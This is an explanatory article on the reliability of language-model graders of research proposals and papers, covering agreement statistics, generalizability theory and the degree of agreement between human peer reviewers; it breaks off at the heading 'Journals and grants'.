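# How reliable are language model graders of open-ended research quality?

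## What does it mean for a model grader of research to be reliable?

A model grader is a language model prompted to score, rank or classify a piece of work. Developers first used such graders to compare chatbot answers, and researchers and funders now try them on research proposals, papers and reports, which have no answer key. Suppose a grader gives a grant proposal 4 out of 5. When the prompt is reworded without changing the criteria, the same model gives it 3. A second model, using the original prompt, gives it 2. If the funder rejects everything below 3, whether this proposal is rejected depends on which model the funder uses. Reliability concerns how much a score depends on the proposal and how much it depends on the set-up, such as the choice of model and the wording of the prompt.

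### What goes in and what comes out

*Model Grading*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) documentation for its testing software, describes the usual setup. The software fills a template with a question, the answer to it, a grading criterion and instructions. The grader writes out its reasoning and ends with a grade in a fixed format, which a pattern-matching rule extracts. When the work is research, the answer is a proposal, a paper or a report (here called an *item*), and the single criterion usually becomes a *rubric*, the written criteria and scale that define what the grader is to judge. Models choose their words with some randomness, so two *runs*, or calls with identical input, can end in different grades. AISI warns that this can happen with borderline answers, and adds that setting the randomness to zero, where a model allows it, reduces the disagreement but doesn't always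 remove it.

A *pointwise* grader scores or labels a single item, while a *pairwise* grader picks the better of two items, sometimes with the option of a tie. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives a typical prompt for each. The pointwise prompt lists helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness as things to consider, then asks for a single integer from 0 to 100. The pairwise prompt asks which of two answers is better. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) ask pointwise graders whether a research idea is novel enough for a top AI conference, and pairwise graders which of two ideas is more novel.

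Comparing two items removes the need for a scale, so no one has to interpret a score of 4. But the order in which the items appear can change the verdict, so Sternlicht and colleagues called each grader three times in each order and took the majority of the six verdicts. In *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026), the grader has to tell a sound experiment proposal from a copy with a planted flaw. It gets full credit only if it chooses correctly in both orders, which lowers the score for pure guessing from 50% to 25%. A pairwise verdict also doesn't show whether either item is good, which a funder with a quality threshold needs to know.

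Many researchers prefer pairwise grading anyway. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), which describes a system for generating research ideas, uses it because earlier studies found that models match human judgment better when they compare than when they assign absolute scores. This advantage may not be general. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) found no significant difference between pairwise and pointwise grading of replies to hateful posts. Many of the models gave every reply the same pointwise score, which made every comparison of those scores a tie, but when a model did vary its scores, pointwise grading could be clearly better.

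The opening example also depends on a distinction between the rubric and the *prompt wording*, which is the phrasing, order and format of an instruction with a fixed rubric. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, bases this distinction on what the grader is meant to measure. Reordering the descriptions of the score levels, or changing the role that the prompt assigns to the model, changes only the wording, whereas adding a criterion changes what is measured, so a different score is not an error. The distinction is less clear in practice. Sternlicht and colleagues tried one prompt without the warning against trivial contributions and another without any definition of novelty. They grant that neither is equivalent to the original, but a reasonable person might have written either one for the same purpose.

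### Where model graders meet research

According to Sternlicht and colleagues, systems that generate research ideas use graders both to filter and refine candidates inside the pipeline and to show that the finished ideas are good. *Distill, Debate, Discover* is an example of the second use, with two models choosing between the proposals of rival systems on novelty, significance, feasibility, clarity and expected effectiveness. A grader inside the pipeline has more influence because its mistakes affect which ideas are written up.

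Grant funders differ widely in how much they use AI to assess proposals. Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, ran six models over 2,267 past applications to two UK research councils as an experiment. They also report that the funder La Caixa already uses language models to identify proposals unlikely to succeed, with a quick human check on the rejections. Salmon (2026), in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, lists AI-assisted assessment among eight measures that UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which oversees the government's research funding, announced in September 2026. That same month, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that an AI tool had rejected half the proposals in a cybersecurity call before any human read them. Times Higher Education's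 *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reported that CRANE, the network behind the call, then promised to redo the review. The European Research Council's *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026) forbids reviewers to obtain any assessment of a proposal's merit from an AI system, even one that runs on their own computer.

In a much larger trial, the AAAI-26 conference on artificial intelligence gave each of 22,977 submissions one clearly labelled AI review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that these reviews contained no scores or recommendations and replaced no human reviewer. The trial therefore produced much evidence on whether people found the comments useful, but none on whether a model would give the same paper the same score twice.

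Graders could also be used in automated alignment research, in which AI systems research how to make AI safe and aligned with human intentions. Ebadian and colleagues argue that such research will need models that can critique, rank or filter proposed experiments before anyone runs them. Work so far has mostly addressed problems where results are easier to measure. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers only problems that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can score, and cautions that its results may not carry over to open-ended research.

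### Reliability and validity

A score is *reliable* to the extent that another acceptable set-up would have produced the same result, and *valid* to the extent that it reflects the quality it is meant to measure. If the three set-ups in the opening example had all given the proposal a 4 and missed a fatal flaw in it, the score would have been reliable but not valid.

Real graders can be consistent and still biased. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models on pairs of chatbot answers. Two of the models, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, repeated their own verdicts almost perfectly (above 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect) but strongly favoured one position on the page. Such a bias is compatible with consistency, since a grader that always picked the first answer would give the same verdict every time. Qwen 3 8B chose the answer in its favoured position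 about 69% of the time, although each answer appeared equally often in both positions.

How reliable a grader appears depends on which variations count as "acceptable". Repeating one prompt on one model measures only the variation due to random sampling. Kishore illustrates the difference with simulated scores for short written requests by learners of English. Across five runs of a single set-up, median agreement was .93. A coefficient on the same zero-to-one scale that also counted changes of prompt wording or model as sources of error was .74. These figures were invented for teaching, so they don't show how large the gap is for any actual model. But repeat runs of a real model also share whatever quirks the model and its prompt have.

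Averaging more scores reduces *random* error, which scatters them in both directions. It doesn't reduce *systematic* error, which pushes scores the same way each time, so the average settles more firmly on the wrong number. Kishore made the simulated graders favor long answers, adding 0.23 points for about every 9.5 extra words. The combined score of three models and four wordings still correlated .88 with the human average. The bias showed up only in a separate check of scores against length, not in the reliability or agreement figures.

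Whether an error is systematic or random can depend on the design of the grading. If a funder uses only one model and that model is harsh, its harshness is a systematic error. If the funder draws several models from a wide pool, one model's harshness acts like random error, because a lenient model may offset it. A bias that all the available models share stays systematic no matter how many of them the funder uses.

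*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) first tests whether a grader stays consistent when the prompt varies, and compares it with human judgment only if it passes. This order is sensible because a score that varies widely with the prompt's phrasing cannot track quality closely. However, passing the consistency test is not evidence that the grader's scores are correct.

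### How to measure agreement

The same few statistics measure reliability when they compare two runs, wordings or models, and provide evidence about validity when they compare a grader with a *gold label*, the judgment that a test treats as correct (usually an expert's). Different statistics can give very different results for the same scores, as five invented proposals show.

| Proposal | Grader A | Grader B | Grader C |
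|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Mean | 3.6 | 2.6 | 3.6 |

Grader B is always exactly one point harsher than A. Grader C is no harsher than A on average but wanders up and down.

**Percent agreement** is the share of items with identical scores. A and B agree on none of the five (0%), and A and C agree on one (20%).

**Pearson correlation** measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line:

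$$r = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

Here $a_i$ is the first grader's score for item $i$ minus that grader's mean score, and $b_i$ is the same for the second grader. Subtracting the means removes any constant difference in severity, so A and B have a correlation of 1.00 even though they never give a proposal the same score. The correlation between A and C is 0.62. If the funder takes the top three proposals, it will choose the same ones with A's scores as with B's, but if it funds every proposal that scores 4 or more, it will fund three with A's scores and only one with B's.

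**Spearman correlation** is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, so it depends only on the order of the scores. If an expert gives four proposals 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a model gives them 4.1, 4.2, 4.3 and 4.9, Spearman is 1.00 and Pearson is 0.90. Thelwall and colleagues used only Spearman to measure performance because models tend to score higher than human reviewers. In one call, the reviewers averaged 4.37 on a six-point scale and the best model averaged 4.70. Spearman is a fair choice for ranking applications, but a high value would not justify letting the model apply a pass mark.

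**Cohen's kappa** corrects percent agreement for luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement to expect if each grader handed out labels at its usual rates without looking at the items. Say a model and an expert each call 90 of 100 proposals weak, and agree on 84. Chance alone would give 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, so kappa is only 0.11. For A and B it is −0.25, worse than chance. Plain kappa treats a miss by one point like a miss by four, and researchers therefore often use a weighted version for scores, in which larger misses count for more.

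Norman and colleagues found that about 85% agreement on MT-Bench, a standard set of chatbot comparisons, corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48. Chance agreement probably explains only part of that drop, since 85% agreement on two equally common labels would give a kappa of 0.70. Much of the rest likely comes from ties, because their percentage leaves out comparisons that humans had called a tie, while their kappa includes them. Readers therefore need to know which cases an agreement percentage includes in order to interpret it.

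**Krippendorff's alpha** starts from disagreement, and works for any number of graders, even with some scores missing:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

For numerical scores, $D_o$ is the average squared difference between two scores for the same item, and $D_e$ is the average squared difference between any two scores in the whole pool. For A and B these are 1 and 2.87, which makes alpha 0.65. For A and C they are 0.8 and 2.31, which gives the same alpha. Alpha therefore doesn't distinguish between a constant difference in severity, which subtracting a point would remove, and scattered disagreement, which no such adjustment can remove.

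The **intraclass correlation** (ICC) is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between items as the graders see them:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{items}} + \sigma^2_{\text{graders}} + \sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}$$

For A and B, the three variances are 1.3, 0.5 and 0, and the ICC is 0.72. A second version of the ICC leaves out the grader term, because severity does not affect a ranking, and comes to 1.00. Readers can't interpret a reported ICC without knowing which version it is. Both versions handle one source of disagreement at a time, here the grader. Generalizability theory extends the same division of variance to wording, model and run together.

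### Why research is harder to grade

Comparing a grader with gold labels assumes that the labels are right, which is a fairly safe assumption for a sum or a computer program. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls a task crisp when success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the answer, as with proving a mathematical result, and fuzzy when the criteria are unclear and reasonable experts may differ. People can still judge some fuzzy tasks reliably. For example, hardly anyone misjudges whether a picture shows a bus, though few could write down the criteria. The paper calls fuzzy tasks *hard-to-supervise* when human judgment on them is systematically flawed, and it places much of research in this group. Its example is the luminiferous aether, which nineteenth-century physicists widely but wrongly believed carried light. A grader tested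 against the best experts of that period would have scored well for endorsing it.

Waiting for results does not settle how good a proposal was either. Thelwall and colleagues point out that a good proposal can fail for reasons outside anyone's control, as when developers abandon a vaccine because of unexpected side effects. Expert opinion remains the usual substitute, but experts often disagree sharply about proposals.

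Researchers who test graders have found partial ways around this, each with a drawback. Sternlicht and colleagues keep only the papers whose reviewers were unanimous on novelty and whose ratings fell at the very top or bottom of their field. This gives more reliable labels but drops the middling cases, where a funder most needs help. Ebadian and colleagues take an experiment from a published paper and alter one detail, typically 2% of the text, so that the experiment no longer supports its claim. The original only has to be sounder than the altered copy on that one point. However, human checkers judged only an estimated 86% of the pairs valid, so some apparent grader errors in that test may be errors in the labels.

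## How does generalizability theory divide up the variance in scores?

Generalizability theory is a statistical method for estimating how much of the variation in a set of scores comes from differences between the items and how much comes from each condition of measurement. Applied to a model grader, it gives separate estimates of the error due to prompt wording, model and run, and can predict how much more reliable a score would be if it were averaged over more of each. Because the method uses no gold labels, it works for research proposals that have no agreed right answer, but it can't show that a grader's scores are correct.

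### Where the method comes from

Classical test theory, which dates from the early twentieth century, treats a score as a true score plus a single error. But an essay mark can be off because the examiner was harsh or because the topic didn't suit the pupil. Adding a second examiner doesn't correct for an unsuitable topic, so anyone who wants to improve the test needs to know how large each error is. Generalizability theory estimates these errors separately using analysis of variance, a technique for splitting total variation into parts with different sources. Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, names Ronald Fisher among the researchers whose work between 1920 and 1955 influenced the theory. The defining account is *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972), by Cronbach, Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam, although Brennan and Liao (2022), in *G Theory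 References*, note that the four did most of the research in the 1960s. Shavelson and Webb published a short primer in 1991, and Brennan published a full textbook in 2001. Recent papers on model graders still cite all three books.

Cronbach and colleagues observed that a decision rarely depends on one particular examiner or day, since others would have served as well. They suggest, in a passage quoted in Shavelson and Webb's *Generalizability Theory* (1981), that the ideal basis for a decision would be something like a person's "mean score over all acceptable observations", which they call the *universe score*. A *facet* is any condition of measurement that could acceptably have been different. For a model grader, the facets are usually the prompt wording, the model and the run. The term "universe score" replaces "true score" because the value depends on which conditions the user accepts.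 For the same proposal, a funder that would accept any capable model needs a different universe score from a funder that would accept only one, and neither score has to equal the proposal's real quality.

Shavelson and Webb illustrate the method with a study of disaster survivors. Two interviewers each spoke to 20 survivors, and two raters scored the interviews for anxiety. Real differences between survivors had a variance of 1.84. Inconsistency between the interviewers over which survivors seemed more anxious had a variance of 1.82, compared with 0.27 for the same inconsistency between the raters, so adding a third interviewer would have improved the scores more than adding a third rater.

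Researchers have only recently applied the method to language models. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) compared human and AI scores on writing tests. When two raters scored two tasks, the reliability coefficient was .81 for humans and .71 for AI.

### The components of a score

Kishore's tutorial covers the case in which every model grades every item several times under every wording. Its example uses scores that Kishore simulated from chosen variances. The items are 120 messages in which learners of English ask a professor for more time. Each of three models grades each message five times under each of four wordings of one rubric, on a scale from 0 to 5, which makes 7,200 scores.

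The score that model $m$ gives item $i$ under wording $w$ on run $r$ is a sum of effects:

$$X_{iwmr} = \mu + \nu_i + \nu_w + \nu_m + \nu_{iw} + \nu_{im} + \nu_{wm} + \nu_{iwm} + \nu_{r:iwm}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, and each $\nu$ is the amount that a particular item, condition or combination adds to or subtracts from the score. Suppose the overall mean is 3. A proposal that averages 4 across all conditions has $\nu_i = +1$, and a model that averages half a point below the overall mean has $\nu_m = -0.5$. The predicted score for that proposal from that model is then $3 + 1 - 0.5 = 3.5$. If the model actually gives it 2.5 on average, the interaction is $\nu_{im} = -1$, which means the model scores this proposal one point lower than its general harshness would explain.

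The effects are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the total variance of the scores:

$$\sigma^2(X) = \sigma^2_i + \sigma^2_w + \sigma^2_m + \sigma^2_{iw} + \sigma^2_{im} + \sigma^2_{wm} + \sigma^2_{iwm} + \sigma^2_{r:iwm}$$

Each term on the right is a *variance component*. Kishore's estimates, from the simulated scores, are as follows.

| Component | What a large value means | Variance | Share |
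|---|---|---|---|
| Item | Items differ in their universe scores | 1.089 | 67.5% |
| Wording | Some wordings bring higher scores for every item | 0.053 | 3.3% |
| Model | Some models are more generous to every item | 0.077 | 4.8% |
| Item × wording | Different wordings rank the items differently | 0.052 | 3.2% |
| Item × model | Different models rank the items differently | 0.154 | 9.5% |
| Wording × model | A wording makes one model more generous than it makes another | 0.009 | 0.5% |
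| Item × wording × model | Particular pairings of wording and model favor particular items | 0.072 | 4.5% |
| Run and residual | Identical calls give different scores | 0.108 | 6.7% |

The largest source of error here is the item-by-model interaction, which is also the hardest to correct, because adding a constant to a model's scores doesn't change which proposals it prefers. Repeating the call doesn't reveal the problem either, because a model tends to show the same preference each time. (Part of this component can also come from a model that spreads its scores more widely than the others without changing their order.)

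A *G-study*, short for generalizability study, estimates the variance components. Take graders A and C from the earlier table of five invented proposals. A gave the proposals 5, 4, 4, 3 and 2, and C gave them 4, 5, 4, 2 and 3. The proposals' average scores are 4.5, 4.5, 4, 2.5 and 2.5, which have a variance of 1.05, but some of that variance is noise. After subtracting the proposal and grader averages, a variance of 0.5 remains in the single scores. Averaging two scores halves this noise variance to 0.25, so the estimated variance from real differences between proposals is 1.05 − 0.25 = 0.8.

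The same subtraction gives a negative estimate for the variance in the graders' severity. A and C both average 3.6, so the variance between their averages is zero. Noise should produce a variance of about 0.5/5 = 0.1 between two averages of five scores, and subtracting this leaves −0.1. Because a true variance can't be negative, Shavelson and Webb report that Cronbach and colleagues suggested replacing such estimates with zero, a reasonable fix that introduces some bias.

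This small design also can't separate a grader's lasting preference for a proposal from chance fluctuation, because each grader scored each proposal only once. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, explains that separating the two requires repeated scores for the same combination of grader and proposal. Kishore's five runs provide these repeated scores.

### Two kinds of error

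A score that a funder acts on may be an average over $n_w$ wordings, $n_m$ models and $n_r$ runs of each combination. Averaging divides each component by the number of separate conditions that contribute to it. When only the ranking of items matters, the *relative* error variance is

$$\sigma^2(\delta) = \frac{\sigma^2_{iw}}{n_w} + \frac{\sigma^2_{im}}{n_m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{iwm}}{n_w n_m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{r:iwm}}{n_w n_m n_r}$$

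Every term involves the item, because only an effect that differs from item to item can change the order. When the level of the score matters, as with a pass mark, severity counts too, and the *absolute* error variance is

$$\sigma^2(\Delta) = \sigma^2(\delta) + \frac{\sigma^2_w}{n_w} + \frac{\sigma^2_m}{n_m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{wm}}{n_w n_m}$$

Each error has its own coefficient. The *generalizability coefficient* uses relative error and the *dependability coefficient* uses absolute error:

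$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_i}{\sigma^2_i + \sigma^2(\delta)} \qquad\qquad \Phi = \frac{\sigma^2_i}{\sigma^2_i + \sigma^2(\Delta)}$$

Both coefficients run from 0 to 1, and $\Phi$ can't exceed $E\rho^2$. According to Brennan, the generalizability coefficient is approximately the expected correlation between two sets of scores for the same items, each made under a new sample of conditions.

The formula for relative error assumes that the same models grade every item using the same wordings. If a funder sent half the proposals to a harsh model and half to a lenient one, the difference in severity would affect the ranking as well as the scores, and the relative error would have to include $\sigma^2_m$.

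For one wording, one model and one run, Kishore's relative error variance is 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072 + 0.108 = 0.386, so the generalizability coefficient is 1.089/(1.089 + 0.386) = .74. Absolute error variance also includes 0.139 for severity, so the dependability coefficient is lower, at .67. The typical error of a single score is the square root of the absolute error variance, or 0.72 points on the six-level scale. A funder with a pass mark of 3 would have reason to doubt the result for any proposal that scored between 2 and 4.

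Brennan also describes a version of the dependability coefficient for a particular pass mark $\lambda$:

$$\Phi(\lambda) = \frac{\sigma^2_i + (\mu - \lambda)^2}{\sigma^2_i + (\mu - \lambda)^2 + \sigma^2(\Delta)}$$

With Kishore's components and a pass mark one point from the average score, this coefficient is .80 instead of .67. It is higher because more items are far from the pass mark, where an error of half a point doesn't change whether they pass. The scores are no more precise, and the higher coefficient doesn't mean that decisions about borderline items are reliable.

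### Where extra calls help

A *D-study*, or decision study, puts the estimated components into these formulas to predict the reliability of designs that nobody has tried yet. Kishore's projections, again for simulated data, include these:

| Wordings × models × runs | Calls per item | $E\rho^2$ | $\Phi$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | .74 | .67 |
| 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | .78 | .71 |
| 4 × 1 × 1 | 4 | .84 | .78 |
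| 1 × 3 × 1 | 3 | .87 | .82 |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | .88 | .84 |
| 4 × 3 × 1 | 12 | .93 | .90 |
| 4 × 3 × 5 | 60 | .94 | .91 |

Running one model with one wording five times costs five times as much as a single run but raises the generalizability coefficient only from .74 to .78. The extra runs divide the run component by five, from 0.108 to 0.022. The other 0.278 of the error stays the same because the wording and the model haven't changed. Even an unlimited number of runs would raise the coefficient only to 1.089/(1.089 + 0.278), or .80.

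Using two wordings with each of two models takes four calls. This design halves the item-by-wording and item-by-model components and divides the remaining two by four, so the error is 0.026 + 0.077 + 0.018 + 0.027 = 0.148 and the coefficient is .88. No single-model design can match this coefficient, because even with unlimited wordings and runs, the item-by-model component of 0.154 would keep it just below .88.

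Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, derives a similar ceiling for comparing whole chatbots. The chatbots take the place of the items, and the test questions become a facet. The important interaction is then between chatbot and grader, and adding questions doesn't reduce it. The same would hold for anyone who uses a grader to compare two systems that generate research ideas. If the grader gives higher scores to one system because of its style, scoring another thousand proposals won't remove that bias and will make a wrong result look more certain.

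Classical test theory doesn't account for such ceilings. Its Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of a longer test by dividing all the error by the number of observations. Brennan shows this failing on data from a Californian science assessment in which raters scored students on five practical tasks. The generalizability coefficient was .70 with one rater, and Spearman–Brown predicts .82 with two. The D-study gave only .72, because most of the error came from different students doing well on different tasks, and a second rater adds no tasks. The dependability coefficient was .70 for five tasks with three raters, which takes 15 scores per student, and .80 for ten tasks with one rater, which takes only ten.

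### Fixed or random models

The components explain why repeated runs in Kishore's data had a Krippendorff's alpha of about .93 when the generalizability coefficient for the same set-up was only .74. When the wording and model never change, their preferences for particular items recur on every run and count as signal:

$$\frac{1.089 + 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072}{1.089 + 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072 + 0.108} = \frac{1.367}{1.475} = .93$$

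The denominator is 1.475, as in the calculation of .74. The only difference is that three interactions now count as signal instead of error.

A facet is *random* if the conditions in the study stand for a larger pool of acceptable ones, and *fixed* if they are the only ones of interest. The check on repeated runs treats both wording and model as fixed. Treating only the model as fixed gives .84 for a single call. For Kishore's full panel of three models and four wordings, treating the models as fixed raises the generalizability coefficient from .93 to .98 and the dependability coefficient from .90 to .96.

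These higher numbers, which come from treating the models as fixed, are legitimate, but they only let a funder claim that this panel would score the proposals much the same way under other acceptable wordings. Claiming that other capable models would do so too requires treating the models as random.

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) treats wordings as random and models as fixed, because people choose their graders deliberately and seldom want to draw conclusions about a population of models. Messing also fixes the temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's output is, comparing it to a dose that someone selects. This suits an internal pipeline that will keep using the same models, but it suits a grant decision less well, because an applicant who loses under one model can reasonably ask whether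 another capable model would have decided otherwise. Kishore warns that companies update proprietary models without notice, so next year's panel may also differ from this year's even if the model names are the same.

Researchers who treat models as random must also decide what pool the models come from. On MT-Bench, the set of chatbot comparisons mentioned earlier, Anand estimated the highest generalizability coefficient that one grader could reach with unlimited questions. The estimate was .60 for a pool of nine graders, including an older model and a deliberately weak one, and .80 for only the six current ones. A coefficient for "language model graders" in general means little unless the researchers say which models they would have accepted as graders.

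Brennan, drawing on work by the measurement theorist Kane, explains why standardization can backfire. On this argument, the coefficient of .74 for Kishore's single set-up is the product of two factors. The first is .93, for how well one score reflects the long-run average for the same wording and model. The second is 1.089/1.367, or .80, for how well that average reflects the wider universe score. If the model's scoring were more idiosyncratic, the first factor would rise but the product would fall. The model could therefore look more consistent on repeat runs while being a worse guide to the scores other models would give.

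### Where the rubric comes in

Prompt wordings are interchangeable only if they use the same rubric. Messing adds that they should also share the answer format, the scoring mode and the amount of reasoning requested. The rubric can enter the analysis in two ways, depending on how the score will be used.

A funder may regard its rubric as the definition of quality. The separate criteria, such as novelty and feasibility, are then a facet within it, and usually a fixed one. Huebner, Skar and Huang (2025), in *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory*, show what this choice does to real scores. Two trained raters scored 419 texts by Norwegian schoolchildren on eight scales, including organization, vocabulary and spelling. About 14% of the variance came from pupils doing better on some scales than on others. If the eight scales are a sample from a larger pool of ways to judge writing, this variation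 is error, and the dependability coefficient is .89. If the scales are fixed, it becomes part of the universe score, whose variance rises from 0.56 to

$$\sigma^2_i + \frac{\sigma^2_{ic}}{n_c} = 0.56 + \frac{0.16}{8} = 0.58$$

where $c$ stands for criterion. The coefficient is then .95. Huebner and colleagues point out that someone with a different theory of writing might have chosen very different scales, and they caution against fixing a facet merely to get a better number.

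A funder that has published its criteria has a stronger case for treating them as fixed, because it will apply the same ones again. If a proposal is novel but hard to carry out, the gap between its scores on those two criteria then isn't error. Averaging the scores can hide such gaps, so Huebner and colleagues also run a multivariate analysis, which estimates separate variance components for each scale and the correlations between scales after removing error. Two of their scales ranked the pupils identically, with an estimated correlation of 1.00, while another correlated only .57 to .65 with the rest. The multivariate analysis also lets the user give some criteria more weight than others.

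Someone who wants to know whether a proposal is good research, not just whether it meets one funder's criteria, may treat that funder's rubric as one of several acceptable ones. The rubric is then a random facet. The universe score is the average over all acceptable rubrics, and the item-by-rubric interaction counts as error. Suppose a bold but difficult proposal gets 5 under a rubric that stresses novelty and 2 under one that stresses feasibility. A funder that wants novelty can disregard the 2 because it measures something else, but a researcher who considers both rubrics fair definitions of good research would take the three-point gap as a sign of how far off a score from either could be.

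This second approach treats the rubrics as equally good, and they may not be. On identical questions, Anand replaced a general 0–5 rubric with MT-Bench's own template, which has a ten-point scale and reference answers. The number of graders needed for a generalizability coefficient of .80 fell from 18 to 3. The template, the scale and the reference answers all changed together, so the improvement can't be attributed to the rubric alone. Still, dropping the less reliable version was a better choice than averaging over both.

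### Limits of the method

Shavelson and Webb call the estimation of variance components the theory's "Achilles heel", because the estimates are unstable at ordinary sample sizes. The problem is worst for facets with few conditions. Kishore's 95% interval runs from 0.016 to 0.996 for the wording component, estimated from four wordings, and from 0.020 to 4.136 for the model component, estimated from three models. With everything else in the formula unchanged, the dependability coefficient for a single call is .70 at the low end of the model interval and .19 at the high end. That range is too wide to be of much use to a funder with a pass mark. This problem does not affect the generalizability coefficient, which leaves out severity.

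The interval for the item-by-model component is much narrower, from 0.126 to 0.191, because all 120 items contribute to it. But it holds only if other models would disagree about as much as these three do, and Anand's results give reason to doubt that, since they shifted when the pool changed. Kishore recommends six to ten wordings, which take little effort to write. Usable models are scarcer, so researchers may have to report a wide interval or treat the models as fixed and make narrower claims.

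The method also treats scores as if they lay on an evenly spaced scale, so that going from 1 to 2 is the same improvement as going from 4 to 5. Stanford AIMS Lab considers this usually defensible with five or more roughly evenly spaced levels. It works less well when a model almost never gives the top score. Such a model marks down only the best items, which the ordinary analysis registers partly as a disagreement about quality. An alternative is to assume that each item has a hidden quality $\eta$ on a continuous scale, and that the grader has a threshold $\tau_k$ for awarding at least $k$:

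$$P(X \geq k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\eta - \tau_k)}}$$

A grader's reluctance to give 5s then appears as a high top threshold, separate from the quality of the items. This kind of model is more complicated. Kishore suggests checking the results against one when many scores are at the top or bottom of the scale.

Each coefficient is an average over a group of items, and the error can vary a lot within that group. When Messing had models judge whether chatbot answers were safe, the variance between runs was about 30 times as large for questions on sex crimes as for questions on specialized advice. A coefficient of .74 for a whole grant call could likewise combine stable scores for hopeless proposals with erratic scores for proposals near the cutoff.

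Generalizability theory cannot detect a bias shared by every wording, model and run, because the bias affects an item's score in the same way under all conditions and so becomes part of the universe score. Such a bias can make a grader look more reliable than it would otherwise. In Kishore's data, the universe-score variance was 1.089 for the graders and 0.871 for the simulated human raters, and Kishore attributes part of the excess to the graders' built-in bias toward long messages. With a variance of 0.871 and the same error, the coefficient for a single call would have been .69 instead of .74.

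## How far do human experts agree about research quality?

Researchers usually test a model grader by comparing its scores with those of experts. But experts who read the same paper or proposal often disagree, which limits how well any grader can do on such a test. In most large studies, the scores of two independent reviewers correlate at only about 0.2 to 0.35.

### Two committees for the same papers

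NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice sent some of its submissions to two separate committees. In 2014 the organizers did this with about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions, and each committee had its own reviewers, at least three per paper. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees made different decisions on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 26%. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

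Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, without telling the committees (*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, 2023). The committees disagreed on 203 papers (23%). Two committees accepting papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on 35%, so Cohen's kappa was about .34. Again, each committee rejected about half of what the other accepted. They agreed least about the best work. One committee chose 29 papers for talks or special mention and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

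The two committees' average scores correlated at .575 before discussion. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, counted about 3.9 reviews per paper at that conference, and averages agree better than single reviews do. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability $R_k$ of an average of $k$ reviewers when two single reviewers correlate at $\rho$:

$$R_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

Solving it for $\rho$ gives .575/(3.9 − 2.9 × .575), or about .26 for two single reviewers.

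Cortes and Lawrence got a much higher figure for 2014 with a different method. They divided the variance of individual review scores into paper quality as seen by all reviewers (1.28), the reviewer's general harshness (0.24) and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper (1.27). With harshness removed, reviewers share about half the variance, which implies a correlation of .50 between two reviewers. Cortes and Lawrence consider this consistent with the correlation of .55 between the committees' scores. However, the committees' scores were averages of at least three reviews, and if single reviewers correlated at .50, those averages should have correlated at about .75. Discussion among reviewers may explain part of the gap. Huang warns that when reviewers of a paper move toward each other's scores, this kind of model treats the convergence as information about the paper.

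Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, study another large machine learning conference. They estimate that two first-round reviews of the same paper correlated at .27 for ICLR 2023 and .19 for ICLR 2027, whose reviews came out in late 2026. Between 2023 and 2025, reviewers of the same paper disagreed no more than before, but the papers became harder to tell apart, with fewer clearly high ratings. In 2025, rebuttal and discussion raised the correlation between recorded scores from .15 to .33. At NeurIPS 2021, where two committees reviewed the same papers, discussion raised the correlation between committees only from .575 to .586. Reviewers who agree after discussion may therefore still disagree with another group of reviewers.

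*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) provides a human baseline for pairwise grading, based on reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. When one reviewer scored one paper above another, a second reviewer agreed on the order 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Journals and grants

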